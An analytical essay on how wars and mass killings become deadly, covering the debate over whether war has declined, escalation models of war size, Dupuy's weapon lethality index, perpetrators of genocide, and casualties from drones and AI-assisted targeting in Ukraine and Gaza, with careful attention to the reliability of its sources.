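The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence of nearly every kind, including war, has declined over the centuries. He measured deaths as a share of the people alive at the time, and much of the dispute over his claim is about whether that is the right measure. Scaled to the population of 2015, the death toll of the An Lushan rebellion is about 390 million, and that of the Second World War is about 230 million. Without scaling, the Second World War killed more than five times as many people as the rebellion.

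Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, applied both measures to the same 570 wars, including civil wars, from 1816 to 2007. For each year, he tested whether large wars made up a smaller share of all wars afterwards. With counts of battle deaths, the probability of a decline never rose above 0.37. With deaths divided by world population, it passed 0.66, the level at which the UN's climate panel calls an outcome "likely", and 1947 was the best candidate for the turning point. For most sizes, large wars since then have been about half as common as expected from the earlier record. His result depends on the recorded tolls being accurate to within a factor of about three.

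Clauset objects to dividing war deaths by world population because doing so assumes that wars grow in proportion to population. On that assumption, doubling the population of Canada would make a war in Yemen more violent. The world's population has grown so fast since 1800 that dividing by it almost automatically produces a declining death rate, even if wars are as large and as frequent as ever.

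This is a good objection to using the adjusted figures as evidence that the causes of war have weakened, but they are still useful for estimating how likely a person is to die in a war. That estimate requires dividing deaths by population, and by that measure the period since 1947 has probably been safer. The plain counts are the right figures for estimating how many people the next large war might kill, and they show no convincing decline.

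The political scientist Bear Braumoeller replied to Pinker in *Only the Dead* (2019) by separating how often states start conflicts from how deadly the conflicts become. He found that states used force against each other less often after the Cold War, but not during it. He found no sign that wars, once started, were less likely to become very large than in the nineteenth century. This weakens the case for optimism, since the largest wars cause most war deaths.

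The case for decline also rests on evidence, which Clauset himself cites, that alliances, trade and democracy make war between particular countries less likely. But these can weaken or reverse. The number of conflicts between states rose to eight in 2025, the most since the series began in 1946, according to NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* (2026). That number is a weak guide to deaths, because it counts a border clash and the war in Ukraine equally.

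### How wars become large

A war can become large by starting with intense fighting, lasting a long time or escalating. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) compares these explanations using yearly battle deaths in 299 civil wars and 22 wars involving states from 1946 to 2008. It measures escalation by dividing each year's deaths by the previous year's. In Guatemala's civil war, for example, deaths rose fivefold in the early 1980s, from about 2,000 a year to 10,000, and then fell.

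The length of a war explained little of its death toll. One insurgency in Ethiopia had killed an estimated 650 people in 25 years, while the last four years of China's civil war killed more than a million. Fighting was as likely to intensify from one year to the next as to ease. Each further year of war carried about a 10% risk that deaths would double and a 1% risk that they would rise tenfold or more. Civil wars tended to become less intense once they passed about 500 deaths a year, but large wars between states showed no such tendency. States can tax, conscript and bring in allies, so they can keep escalating for longer than most rebels can.

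The researchers then simulated civil wars by drawing a starting size, a length and a series of yearly changes from the real data. The sizes of the simulated wars closely matched those of real ones. Without the yearly changes, the simulation produced too few wars with between 1,000 and 100,000 deaths.

The evidence for wars between states is thinner, because the data contained only 97 year-to-year changes from 18 such wars. To simulate these wars, the researchers used the year-to-year changes from civil wars, made the starting sizes 20 times larger and allowed two rounds of escalation a year. The simulation then reproduced the power law, which shows that escalation could produce it. But the adjustments were partly a matter of choice, and other versions of the model fit as well. In the paper, published in *Science Advances* in August 2026, Clauset and colleagues called escalation a "plausible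 mechanism" for the power law.

Single attacks within a war vary less in size than whole wars do. *Patterns in conflict dynamics in Yemen and Syria* gives exponents mostly between 2.5 and 3.5 for deadly events in those two wars, although with weak statistical support. This fits the idea that a war reaches an enormous death toll through mounting violence over months and years rather than in one extremely deadly day, though a nuclear war could be an exception.

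Escalation also makes the toll of any particular war very hard to predict. For a hypothetical civil war in the United States starting in 2025, the model's most likely toll is around 10,000 battle deaths, but most simulated outcomes fall between 1,000 and a million. Knowing more about the conflict may not help much. ScienceBlog's *Why Modern Algorithms Still Struggle to Forecast Conflict* describes a study of nearly three decades of African conflicts. Machine learning reliably sorted the conflicts into three types, but knowing a conflict's type was almost no help in predicting how many people would die.

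### Why the models cannot assess a new weapon

These estimates all assume that the process producing wars stays the same. Clauset's 43%, for example, is the chance of another war on the scale of the Second World War if the next century's wars come from the same distribution as those of 1823 to 2003. A new weapon might change that distribution, and the model cannot account for such a change.

Clauset finds no clear change in the sizes of wars between the era of muskets and that of guided missiles, and calls this a mystery. Perhaps weapons matter less than politics. But new technologies have also had opposing effects. Van Weezel notes that armies grew from about 1859, as railways let states move more soldiers, and shrank from about 1970, as guided missiles improved. Better military medicine has also saved many soldiers who would once have died of their wounds. A weapon could make war much deadlier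 without visibly changing the death totals if changes like these offset its effect.

States have used nuclear weapons in only one war, so the record of war sizes contains almost no information about what a large nuclear exchange would do. Cirillo and Taleb point out that a Roman war could not kill anyone in Australia, whereas modern technology could in principle kill everyone. Nearly all of the 565 conflicts they study took place before that was possible.

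AI-enabled weapons might make the first weeks of a war deadlier, speed up escalation or make it easier for leaders to stop fighting. Each of these effects would change a different number in the escalation model, but none of those numbers can be estimated from wars fought before such weapons existed.

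## What weapons could kill and what they have killed

Past wars are a poor guide to how deadly a new weapon will be, so military analysts have tried assessing the weapon itself. In the early 1960s, the US Army asked the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization, a small research group led by retired colonel Trevor Dupuy, to measure how the lethality of weapons had changed since antiquity. The group's 1964 report, *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality*, gives every important weapon from the sword to the hydrogen bomb a single score for lethality.

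### Dupuy's index

Dupuy imagined an hour of ideal use against men packed so tightly that each had four square feet of ground. Nobody ducks or runs away, and the ammunition never runs out. For most weapons the calculation is:

index = strikes per hour × men hit per strike × chance that a hit disables × range factor × accuracy × reliability

The range factor is 1 + √(range in yards ÷ 1,000), so a weapon that reaches 1,000 yards scores twice as much as one with no reach. Dupuy's group admitted choosing the formula's constant "somewhat arbitrarily and intuitively".

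A swordsman lands 100 blows an hour, and one in five disables a man. Accuracy, reliability and range each count as 1, so the sword's index is 20. The US Army's 105 mm howitzer fires 100 shells an hour. Each burst covers 6,750 square feet, an area holding about 1,690 men, and the group assumed it would put all of them out of action. The howitzer's range of 12,000 yards gives a factor of 4.46. With 90% accuracy and 95% reliability, its index is 100 × 1,690 × 4.46 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 644,000.

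| Weapon | Index | Multiple of the sword |
|---|---|---|
| Sword or pike | 20 | 1 |
| 17th-century musket | 19 | 1 |
| 18th-century flintlock | 47 | 2 |
| Mid-19th-century rifle | 154 | 8 |
| First World War machine gun | 12,730 | 640 |
| 105 mm howitzer | 644,000 | 32,000 |
| Second World War fighter-bomber | 3,037,900 | 150,000 |
| 20-kiloton nuclear bomb | 48,550,000 | 2.4 million |
| One-megaton nuclear bomb | 661,500,000 | 33 million |

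The musket scores slightly below the sword because men who stand still are as easy to stab as to shoot. The index also counts disabled men, who may survive, and the range factor multiplies the howitzer's score by more than four without increasing the number of men in the target crowd. Dupuy's group gave the nuclear bombs no range factor and counted only their blast, leaving out heat and radiation. For these reasons, the ranking of the weapons is more useful than the ratios between their scores.

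The score for the 20-kiloton bomb amounts to 48.55 million men disabled in about seven square miles. The bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki had a yield of about 21 kilotons and killed some 70,000 people by the end of 1945, about 1/700 of that number. Most of the difference is due to population density, because the score implies about seven million people per square mile and no city has ever been that crowded.

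### How armies spread out

Soldiers spread out as weapons improved. Dupuy's group added up the index values of all the weapons in a typical force of 100,000 men from each of four periods and compared each total with the area the force occupied.

| Period | Total index of the force | Area occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars | 5.5 million | 8 square miles |
| American Civil War | 14.3 million | 10 square miles |
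| First World War | 232.8 million | 140 square miles |
| Second World War | 1,280.5 million | 1,727 square miles |

Between Napoleon's time and the Second World War, the index rose 233-fold and the area per soldier rose 215-fold. Seven square miles of battlefield would have held about 87,000 soldiers in Napoleon's time, but only about 400 at the average density of the Second World War. A nuclear bomb dropped on an army spread that thinly would have killed few people.

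The two match less closely in between. By the First World War, the index had risen 42-fold but the area only 17-fold, which Dupuy's group took as a sign that armies had not yet adapted to their weapons. The main volume of *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* puts the usual delay between adopting a weapon and learning to use it fully at about 20 years. It also concludes that before the atomic bomb, no weapon changed the balance of power until armies found tactics that suited it.

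Meanwhile, the share of a force lost in a day of battle fell. *Finding the Important Factors in Battle Outcomes* (Yigit, 2000) calculated this share from a US Army database of 660 battles. The paper describes the losses as deaths, but they appear to include the wounded.

| Period | Attackers' daily losses | Defenders' daily losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1620–1695 | 18.1% | 26.3% |
| 1695–1805 | 15.5% | 14.9% |
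| 1805–1870 | 7.3% | 14.9% |
| 1871–1920 | 5.0% | 11.4% |
| 1920–1973 | 1.4% | 4.4% |

Part of this decline comes from counting losses by the day. A battle in the Thirty Years' War lasted a day or two, while the Second World War battles in the database lasted more than four days on average. Dividing Yigit's average losses by his average strengths gives the share lost over a whole battle. That share fell from 22% in the Thirty Years' War to 8% in the Second World War for attackers, but rose from 27% to 32% for defenders. A few enormous battles weigh heavily in the later figures. Even so, a defending army was not obviously safer in 1944 than in 1632, though its losses were spread over more days.

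Armies lost about as large a share of their men on the worst days of the world wars as in Napoleonic battles. According to the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization, forces lost 18% of the men engaged in a day of intensive combat in Normandy in July 1944, and 20.5% in a similar day of the Meuse-Argonne offensive of 1918. Napoleonic armies lost 15% in a typical victory and 20% in a typical defeat.

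Dupuy believed that daily losses fell mainly because armies spread out. This is plausible, because a shell hits fewer men when they are scattered, but it has been hard to confirm. Christopher Lawrence of the Dupuy Institute, which carries on Dupuy's research, found that daily losses were roughly level from 1600 until the Napoleonic Wars and fell only afterwards. He also found about as many soldiers per kilometre of front in the American Civil War as in Napoleon's battles, even though daily losses were lower. Something other than spacing must have helped, and he suggests longer firing ranges and better use of cover. When he tried to fit a formula linking dispersion to casualties across the whole record, he "could not get any type of fit".

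Estimates of the spacing are shaky too. Yigit calculates that each attacker had 296 square metres in the American Civil War and 13,777 in the Second World War, 47 times as much. But he assumed that every battle in a given war had the same depth, 3 kilometres in the first case and 57 in the second. The difference in assumed depth alone multiplies the area per attacker by 19, and much of the extra depth held supply and support troops. The evidence still supports a more modest conclusion, that soldiers who can dig in, scatter and keep their distance have prevented deadlier weapons from causing proportionately more deaths.

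Civilians can do much less of this. They live where the housing, work and water are, and a city that spread out like an army would no longer function. Britain moved about 1.5 million people, mostly children and mothers, out of its cities in the first days of September 1939, but many went home within months because the bombing had not started. Evacuation had reduced Hiroshima's population by August 1945, but on the morning of the attack thousands of schoolchildren were in the city centre, where officials had sent them to clear firebreaks. An attacker may also stop people from leaving.

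### High tolls from simple weapons, and the reverse

In Rwanda, Hutu extremists and the people they recruited killed between 500,000 and 800,000 people, nearly all of them Tutsi, in about 100 days from April 1994. That is an average of 5,000 to 8,000 deaths a day, which equals the death toll of the Hiroshima bombing every two and a half to four weeks. A later government census of victims attributed about 38% of the deaths to machetes, 17% to clubs and 15% to firearms. A machete would score about 20 on Dupuy's index.

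Firearms mattered more than their share of deaths suggests. At churches, schools and hospitals where thousands of Tutsi had gathered, soldiers and police often attacked first with guns and grenades, and crowds with machetes killed the survivors. The economist Philip Verwimp found that firearms were more common in the larger massacres. Roadblocks, identity cards that listed ethnicity and search parties organised by local officials brought victims within the killers' reach. An index of weapons would not include these, and Dupuy's calculation assumes that every blow has a victim within reach.

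The capture of El Fasher, in Sudan's Darfur region, followed a similar pattern with heavier weapons. The Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group at war with the Sudanese army, besieged the city for 18 months and took it in October 2025. The UN human rights office counted over 6,000 people killed by the fighters in three days, according to UN News' *Like a scene out of a horror movie*. About 500 people died when fighters fired heavy weapons into a crowd of 1,000 sheltering at a university dormitory. Fighters also executed boys and men under 50 whom they accused, often based on ethnicity, of helping the army.

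At least 4,400 of the documented victims died in El Fasher and more than 1,600 on the roads out, allAfrica reports. Trying to disperse exposed those on the roads. The count rests on interviews with just over 140 victims and witnesses, and the UN office considers the real toll "undoubtedly significantly higher". El Fasher accounted for most of the 2025 rise in UCDP's count of one-sided killings, which implies that more than 31,000 people were killed there.

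Hiroshima is the standard example of what an advanced weapon can do, but its death toll is still uncertain. American estimates from the 1940s put it at about 70,000, while later Japanese estimates put it at about 140,000 by the end of 1945. The equivalent figures for Nagasaki are about 40,000 and 70,000. The higher estimates include more of the soldiers, conscripted workers and others missing from city records, as well as people who died of burns and radiation sickness in the following months.

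Conventional weapons had already killed on the scale of the Hiroshima bomb. On the night of 9–10 March 1945, 279 American bombers burned down a large part of Tokyo and killed some 80,000 to 100,000 people. Hiroshima took a single aircraft, so the atomic bomb's advantage in 1945 was that it killed faster and with less effort, more than that it killed more people. The United States and the Soviet Union later built thousands of bombs, many of them far more powerful, which together could kill far more people than the bombs of 1945. They have never used these weapons on people, so the gap between how many people nuclear weapons could kill and how many they have killed is wider now than it was in 1945.

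Unlike the killers in Rwanda, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had a widely feared weapon and killed few people with it. Its members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and on five trains in the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The attacks killed eight people in Matsumoto and 14 in Tokyo, including one victim of each attack who died many years later. Thousands more sought treatment. The cult had trained chemists, a purpose-built factory and, by most accounts, tens of millions of dollars, but it made the sarin hurriedly and released it crudely. Its attempts to use biological agents caused no confirmed deaths.

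In 2003 a man with no organisation behind him set fire to a subway train in Daegu, South Korea, and 192 people died. The comparison with the Tokyo sarin attack partly reflects luck. The Tokyo attack might have killed many more people if the agent had been purer, and the Daegu fire might have killed fewer if a second train had not pulled in alongside. A calculation of capability leaves out luck, as well as the mistakes people make when they build a complicated weapon in secret and cannot test it properly.

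### Victims per participant

One way to compare these cases is to divide the deaths by the number of people who took part. For Rwanda, the political scientist Scott Straus estimated in *How Many Perpetrators Were There in the Rwandan Genocide?* (2004) that between 175,000 and 210,000 people joined in an attack meant to kill or seriously injure a civilian. The table adds Treblinka, the camp in occupied Poland where Nazi Germany murdered Jews with engine exhaust.

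| Case | Deaths | People counted | Deaths per person counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | 500,000–800,000 | 175,000–210,000 attackers | 2.4–4.6 |
| Tokyo subway | 14 | 10 attackers, including drivers | 1.4 |
| Treblinka | 780,000–925,000 | about 150 camp staff | 5,200–6,200 |
| Hiroshima, by aircrew | 70,000–140,000 | 12 | 5,800–11,700 |
| Hiroshima, by bomb programme | 70,000–140,000 | about 130,000 | 0.5–1.1 |

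The ratio for Hiroshima changes by a factor of about 11,000 depending on who counts as a participant. The 130,000 people in the last row are roughly the peak workforce of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. Since they also built the Nagasaki bomb, it is fairer to count deaths in both cities, which gives a ratio of 0.8 to 1.6. Including everyone who ever worked on the project, perhaps half a million people, lowers the ratio to between 0.2 and 0.4, well below Rwanda's.

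Either way of counting is valid, but a fair comparison has to use the same one for each case. The crew of the *Enola Gay*, the aircraft that bombed Hiroshima, correspond to the men with machetes. The factory workers correspond to everyone who made the Rwandan genocide possible, including officials, broadcasters and the merchants who imported the machetes, and nobody has counted those people. Similarly, Treblinka's 150 staff could kill so many only because police emptied the ghettos and railway workers ran the trains.

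If the ratio of deaths to people involved counts only those who carry out the killing, it shows how few willing people an organiser needs at that point. A dozen airmen were enough to bomb Hiroshima, whereas the organisers in Rwanda had to recruit about one in every six or seven Hutu men. If the ratio counts everyone who worked on the programme, it shows how much labour each death took, which depends on how often the weapon has been used. The Manhattan Project's factories could have kept producing bombs, and each further attack would have raised the number of deaths per worker without requiring another 130,000 people.

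The ratio does not measure guilt, since most of the project's workers did not know what they were making, while everyone in Straus's count had joined an attack. It is also an average, and individuals differed widely. Some Rwandans went along with a group that killed one person, while a few soldiers and militiamen killed dozens. Treblinka's place in the table shows that the ratio is not a reliable measure of technology either. Its staff used an engine, sealed rooms and deception, and killed nearly as many people each as the lower estimate for the crew of a nuclear bomber.

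### Whether people resist killing

If most people find it very hard to kill, the need for many participants would be a safeguard. The best-known evidence comes from S.L.A. Marshall, a US Army historian who interviewed infantrymen soon after combat in the Second World War. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), he claimed that only 15% to 25% of riflemen who could have fired in a given action did so. He later reported that the figure was about 55% in Korea. Dave Grossman, a former army officer, argued in *On Killing* (1995) that Marshall had found a deep human resistance to killing, and that more realistic training had since overcome it.

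Marshall's numbers probably have no data behind them. The military historian Roger Spiller examined them in 1988 and found no statistics on firing in Marshall's surviving notebooks. An officer who had accompanied Marshall to the interviews could not recall him asking who had fired. Marshall also gave inconsistent accounts of how many companies he had interviewed, and Spiller doubted he had time for the roughly 400 he sometimes claimed. Robert Engen later studied questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers completed during the same war. The officers seldom complained that their men would not shoot, and some said their men shot too much.

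Even a reliable firing rate would not show why soldiers held their fire. A rifleman may see no target, want to avoid giving away his position or be too frightened to lift his head. Charles Ardant du Picq, a French officer who surveyed his colleagues in the nineteenth century, thought fear was the central problem of battle. Rifles are also not the main cause of death in large modern wars. The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization attributes at least 40% of casualties in the two world wars to bullets and other non-explosive weapons, which leaves up to 60% for shells, bombs and grenades, whose users often cannot see whom they hit.

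Perpetrators of mass killing are a better test, because they usually stood close to victims who could not fight back. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning studied a German police battalion of about 500 mostly middle-aged reservists. Before its first massacre, at the Polish village of Józefów in July 1942, the commander offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen accepted. Others slipped away or asked for different duties once the shooting began, and Browning estimates that 10% to 20% of those assigned to shoot avoided it. The rest killed about 1,500 Jews that day, many of them women and children. The battalion went on to shoot at least 38,000 people, an average of about 76 per man.

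Many of the policemen were distressed after Józefów, and some were sick. Their reluctance did not stop most of them, and later massacres troubled them less. Fear of punishment does not explain this well, since historians have found no case in which the Nazi authorities executed a German for refusing to shoot civilians. Browning stressed conformity and deference to authority. Daniel Goldhagen, who used many of the same court records, argued that the men killed willingly because they hated Jews. Neither explanation depends on the men having unusual personalities.

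Straus's interviews with 210 convicted perpetrators in Rwanda support the same conclusion. Most of them described pressure from other Hutus and fear of the advancing Tutsi rebels more than hatred of their neighbours. Prisoners have a reason to say they were pressured, but so many people took part that a strong general inability to kill seems unlikely. More than four-fifths of Hutu men did not take part, and some of them hid Tutsi at great risk. It is unknown how many stayed away because they could not bring themselves to kill and how many were never asked.

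During the Holocaust, SS commanders complained that the mass shootings of 1941 were distressing their men, so Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, had subordinates look for methods that would be easier on the killers. They developed vans that killed people with exhaust gas, and then built camps like Treblinka, where staff forced Jewish prisoners to handle the bodies.

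## Deaths from drones and AI-assisted targeting in current wars

In Ukraine, a pilot several kilometres behind the front can watch through the camera of a first-person-view (FPV) drone and steer its small explosive into a single soldier. Many FPV drones cost only a few hundred dollars. Drones of all kinds are now usually estimated to cause 70–80% of the casualties in the war, up from under 10% in 2022. People fly most of them, so the rise is weak evidence about what AI adds.

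### Where the casualty estimates come from

The comparison with 2022 comes from *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri). The paragraph with the figures cites only an interview with a captain who commands a Ukrainian drone platoon. He knows the front well, but he has reason to want more drones and probably mainly sees the places where they do the most damage. Elsewhere, the study cites him for a narrower claim, that drones lead 70–80% of combat "in selected sectors". A NATO command supported the study, whose main advice is that NATO should take drones more seriously.

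Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026) repeats the Ifri figures, so it isn't a second estimate. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the Constitution Protection Bureau, a Latvian intelligence service, may be a separate estimate. It attributes 70–80% of the killed and wounded in both armies to drones, but doesn't explain how the bureau got this figure, which may have come from Ukrainian officials. Latvia borders Russia, and the bureau argues that Western support will largely decide whether Ukraine can hold out, so it has a motive to stress the danger from Russia, but less of a motive to exaggerate the role of drones.

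Some Ukrainian claims are higher. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Drones Hit Over 800,000 Russian Military Targets* (2026) reports defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov's claim that drones account for more than 90% of the targets his forces hit, but those targets include vehicles, antennas and other drones. In May 2026 Ukrainian drone units claimed to have hit 181,000 targets and to have killed or seriously wounded 31,530 Russians, or about one person for every six targets. Units earn points for each confirmed strike and exchange them for new equipment, so they have an incentive to claim as many as they can. Euromaidan Press' *Russia now loses more soldiers than it recruits* attributes up to 90% of Russian casualties to FPV drones but gives no source, and it also calls for foreign military intervention on Ukraine's side.

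All these estimates may overstate the share of casualties caused by drones, because drones film their own attacks, while there is usually no video of a shell wounding a soldier in a wood. If a mine badly wounds a soldier and a drone then kills him, the death is likely to be attributed to the drone. The estimates also combine deaths and injuries, and none gives drones' share of deaths alone. Still, the error would have to be very large for drones to account for less than half of all casualties. Both armies also treat drones as the main danger, hiding their tanks and hanging nets over roads.

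### What AI does in the drones

Much of the AI in these drones exists because of jamming, which cuts the radio link between pilot and drone, often in the last few hundred metres of flight, and blocks satellite navigation. Kostiuk and colleagues report that Russian jamming reduced the accuracy of Excalibur, a guided artillery shell, from 70% to 6% during Ukraine's 2023 offensive.

The software that keeps a drone on the target its pilot picked runs on a small add-on computer with its own camera. Basic versions track a patch of contrast in the image. More advanced ones use machine learning to recognise types of object, so the drone stays on a truck even when the background is cluttered. Other software helps drones navigate without satellite signals. The Saker Scout, a Ukrainian reconnaissance drone, can identify 64 types of military target and send back their coordinates.

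Drone swarms remain experimental. Ukrainian units that use software from the company Swarmer usually fly three to eight drones at once, and the software assigns their routes and timing. Kostiuk and colleagues conclude that people make the decision to kill in nearly all such operations. Their evidence is largely interviews and press reports, so it describes normal practice and can't rule out exceptions.

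Drones can also avoid jamming without AI. Some unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them as they fly, usually for 10 to 25 kilometres, and the pilot steers through the cable for the whole flight. Russia has produced these in large numbers since late 2024. They account for an unknown part of the rise in drone casualties, and that part was not due to AI.

AI guidance probably helps drones hit their targets. Kostiuk and colleagues write that even modest aiming software raised hit rates against moving vehicles and dug-in positions, but they give no number. In 2025, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, gave figures of 10–20% without AI guidance and 70–80% with it. At those rates, a unit would need about seven drones to hit one target without the guidance and one or two with it. Better pilots or easier targets may explain part of the difference,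 because the figures don't come from a trial in which the same pilots attacked similar targets with and without the software.

The average drone does far worse than 70%. Euromaidan Press reports that Russia launched 301,000 FPV drones in June 2026 and that Ukraine launches about 50% more, which would be around 450,000. If those drones caused 90% of the 39,300 Russian casualties that Ukraine claimed for the month, Ukraine used about 13 drones per casualty. This is not a hit rate, because many of the drones were aimed at vehicles and equipment, but it suggests that accurate AI guidance could make the same number of drones much deadlier if it became standard.

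### Whether drones added deaths or replaced them

Artillery caused about 80% of casualties at the start of the war, according to Euromaidan Press. Drones could have replaced artillery without increasing the number of deaths. The main evidence on whether they did increase it is the Ukrainian General Staff's daily count of Russian casualties, which Euromaidan Press has added up by year and combined with estimates of how many died.

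| Year | Russian casualties | Estimated deaths | Share of casualties who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 106,000 | 27,000 | 25% |
| 2023 | 253,000 | 77,000 | 30% |
| 2024 | 430,000 | 150,000 | 35% |
| 2025 | 418,000 | 182,000 | 44% |
| 2026 (projected from the first half) | 390,000 | 260,000 | 67% |

Ukraine has an interest in reporting high Russian casualties. The Latvian bureau estimates that more than 25,000 Russians were killed or seriously wounded each month in 2025, or over 300,000 in the year. That is compatible with Ukraine's count of 418,000 if the remaining casualties had lighter wounds.

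Casualties fell by 3% between 2024 and 2025 even though drones caused a growing share of them, so drones seem mostly to have replaced other weapons over those two years. A comparison with 2022, however, suggests that drones added to the total. If drones caused under 10% of casualties in 2022, everything else caused at least 95,000. If they caused 70–80% in 2025, everything else caused between 84,000 and 125,000, about as many as before, and drones added about 300,000. But by 2025 Russia was also sending a larger army forward in constant infantry assaults, which would have led to many more casualties even if its troops had faced shellfire instead of drones, though nobody can say how many.

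As drones multiplied, Russia gave up most of its massed attacks and now sends small groups of soldiers to slip between Ukrainian positions. This exposes fewer soldiers at once, as armies did when they spread out under artillery fire. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s war is getting cheaper* credits this change with lowering casualties while Russia took about a third more territory in 2025 than in 2024. Casualties could therefore stay level even if each exposed soldier were in more danger, because fewer soldiers are exposed.

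The case that drones have added deaths depends on the last column of the table, which is weak because its figures are casualty totals multiplied by an assumed share who died, not counts of the dead. The share for 2025 matches one reported by "I Want to Live", a Ukrainian government project that encourages Russian soldiers to surrender and so has a strong incentive to overstate the share of casualties who die. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, put the 2025 total at about 110,000 dead out of 416,550 casualties. The table shows Russian deaths rising by 32,000 from 2024 to 2025, but replacing its 2025 figure with Syrskyi's turns that rise into a fall of 40,000.

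Independent counts neither confirm nor rule out the table's figures. UCDP's worldwide figure for state-based conflict in 2025 is lower than the table's figure for the Russian army alone, but UCDP often revises its totals upward, so the table could still be right. By the end of 2025, journalists at Mediazona and the BBC's Russian service had confirmed the names of more than 150,000 Russian dead, mostly from obituaries, which rarely identify the weapon.

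More of the wounded probably die now, because drones patrol a strip 15 to 20 kilometres deep and attack the vehicles that collect casualties. The chief doctor of a military hospital in Kharkiv told Reuters that evacuation now takes more than three days on average, and that one soldier had arrived after wearing a tourniquet for over two months. However, Euromaidan Press also reports that the Ukrainian army has five wounded for every soldier killed, and Russia flies FPV drones at Ukrainians in enormous numbers too. If both ratios are accurate, much of the difference must come from how hard each army tries to recover its wounded.

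Drones have probably made front-line injuries more likely to be fatal by delaying rescue, though the projection of two deaths for every man wounded in 2026 deserves little trust. The evidence that drones have increased the number of people hit is even weaker.

### Civilian deaths and the claim that precision spares them

The UN's civilian casualty figures are minimums, but they are more reliable than the military ones. *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (UN human rights office, OHCHR, 2026) reports at least 1,396 civilians killed and 7,978 injured in Ukraine in the first half of 2026, 37% more casualties than a year earlier. Short-range drones killed 418 of these civilians and injured 2,437, up from 218 killed and 1,511 injured in the same months of 2025 (Farge, 2026, *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks*).

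The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Civilian Casualties Soar in Ukraine in the First Half of 2026* (2026) attributes the increase in civilian casualties, counting deaths and injuries together, mainly to long-range missiles and drones, which hit cities far from the front. Short-range drones, however, account for 200 of the 274 additional deaths compared with a year earlier. They had killed at least 395 civilians in more than three years of war by April 2025, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia's short-range drone strikes cause over 3,000 civilian casualties in Ukraine* (2025), and they killed more than that in the first half of 2026.

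Short-range drones killed about 15% of the civilians they hit in the first half of 2026, the same share as all other weapons combined. This fits the idea that drones kill a larger share of the soldiers they hit because those soldiers can't reach a hospital, rather than because the drones' explosive charges are deadlier.

The figure of 418 excludes deaths from the long-range drones that Russia launches at cities. The Conflict Intelligence Team, a group of Russian investigators in exile, counts deaths from drones of every range. It recorded 2,919 civilians killed in 2025, at least 1,376 of them by drones, according to UNN's *2025 became the deadliest year for Ukrainians* (2026).

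Civilian deaths have risen further since June. Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026) reports that short-range drones killed 111 civilians in July, when casualties from these drones reached a monthly record. The war killed at least 2,957 civilians in the ten months to the end of October, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *UN* (2026). In October, glide bombs, which aircraft release from a distance, killed more civilians than short-range drones, 92 against 68. The Bulgarian article *Кървав октомври 2026 г* (2026) notes that a local ceasefire near Kherson may partly explain why that region had fewer casualties. It also reports that Russian authorities claimed at least 149 civilian deaths that month in Russia and occupied Ukraine. The UN monitors could not check most of those claims because they have no access.

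FPV drones are among the most precise weapons. *Russia increasingly attacks Ukrainian civilians with drones* (Oleniak, 2025) reports that they caused most of the civilian harm from short-range drones, although their pilots watch live video of whatever they are about to hit. Advocates argue that precise weapons spare civilians because they need less explosive and miss less often, but pilots can also use that precision to attack civilians. UN monitors have documented pilots deliberately attacking people in private cars, on bicycles and on foot. People in Kherson call it a "human safari". A UN commission of inquiry concluded in May 2025 that Russian drone attacks on civilians there were crimes against humanity. Both Russia and Ukraine deny targeting civilians.

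In these attacks the drones worked as intended. Precision prevents civilian deaths from missed shots when the attacker is aiming at soldiers, but it also lets a pilot chase one cyclist down an open road, which no howitzer crew would attempt. In June 2026 short-range drones killed 89 civilians in Ukraine, while artillery and rockets killed 27. An army that wanted to spare civilians might be able to do so with the same drones, and the humanitarian argument for autonomous weapons also depends on the army wanting to spare them.

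### Lavender and target selection in Gaza

AI can also contribute to deaths by proposing whom to kill. The best-known case is Lavender, a system that the Israeli army allegedly used in Gaza. In April 2024, the magazine *+972* and the Hebrew news site Local Call published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said the army trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said the software scored almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant raised the score, as did often changing phones or addresses.

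The officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. After a sample check found that it was correct about 90% of the time, they spent around 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. A second system alerted them when a target had gone home, and the air force often bombed him there with his family. They said commanders would accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior militant.

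If those numbers are right, one officer could have reviewed the entire list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, and roughly 3,700 of the people on it were marked by mistake. But the army can have bombed only a small part of the list if each strike also killed 15 civilians. Killing all 37,000 people that way would have meant nearly 600,000 deaths, and Gaza's health ministry had counted a little over 70,000 by the end of 2025.

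The Israeli army replied that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. It said that analysts must examine each target independently and that being in the database does not make a person a lawful target.

Part of that reply is hard to believe. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described software that started from known militants and ranked other people by their resemblance to them. He added that people made the final decisions. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the army, has said that another system produced 100 targets a day in Gaza in 2021, when analysts used to produce 50 a year. These statements are good evidence that the army had such tools and that they sped up its work. The claims about 20-second reviews, 90%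 accuracy and permitted civilian deaths rest on the accounts of the six officers, which agree. Checking those claims would require the list, the scores and the strike records, and the army has released none of these.

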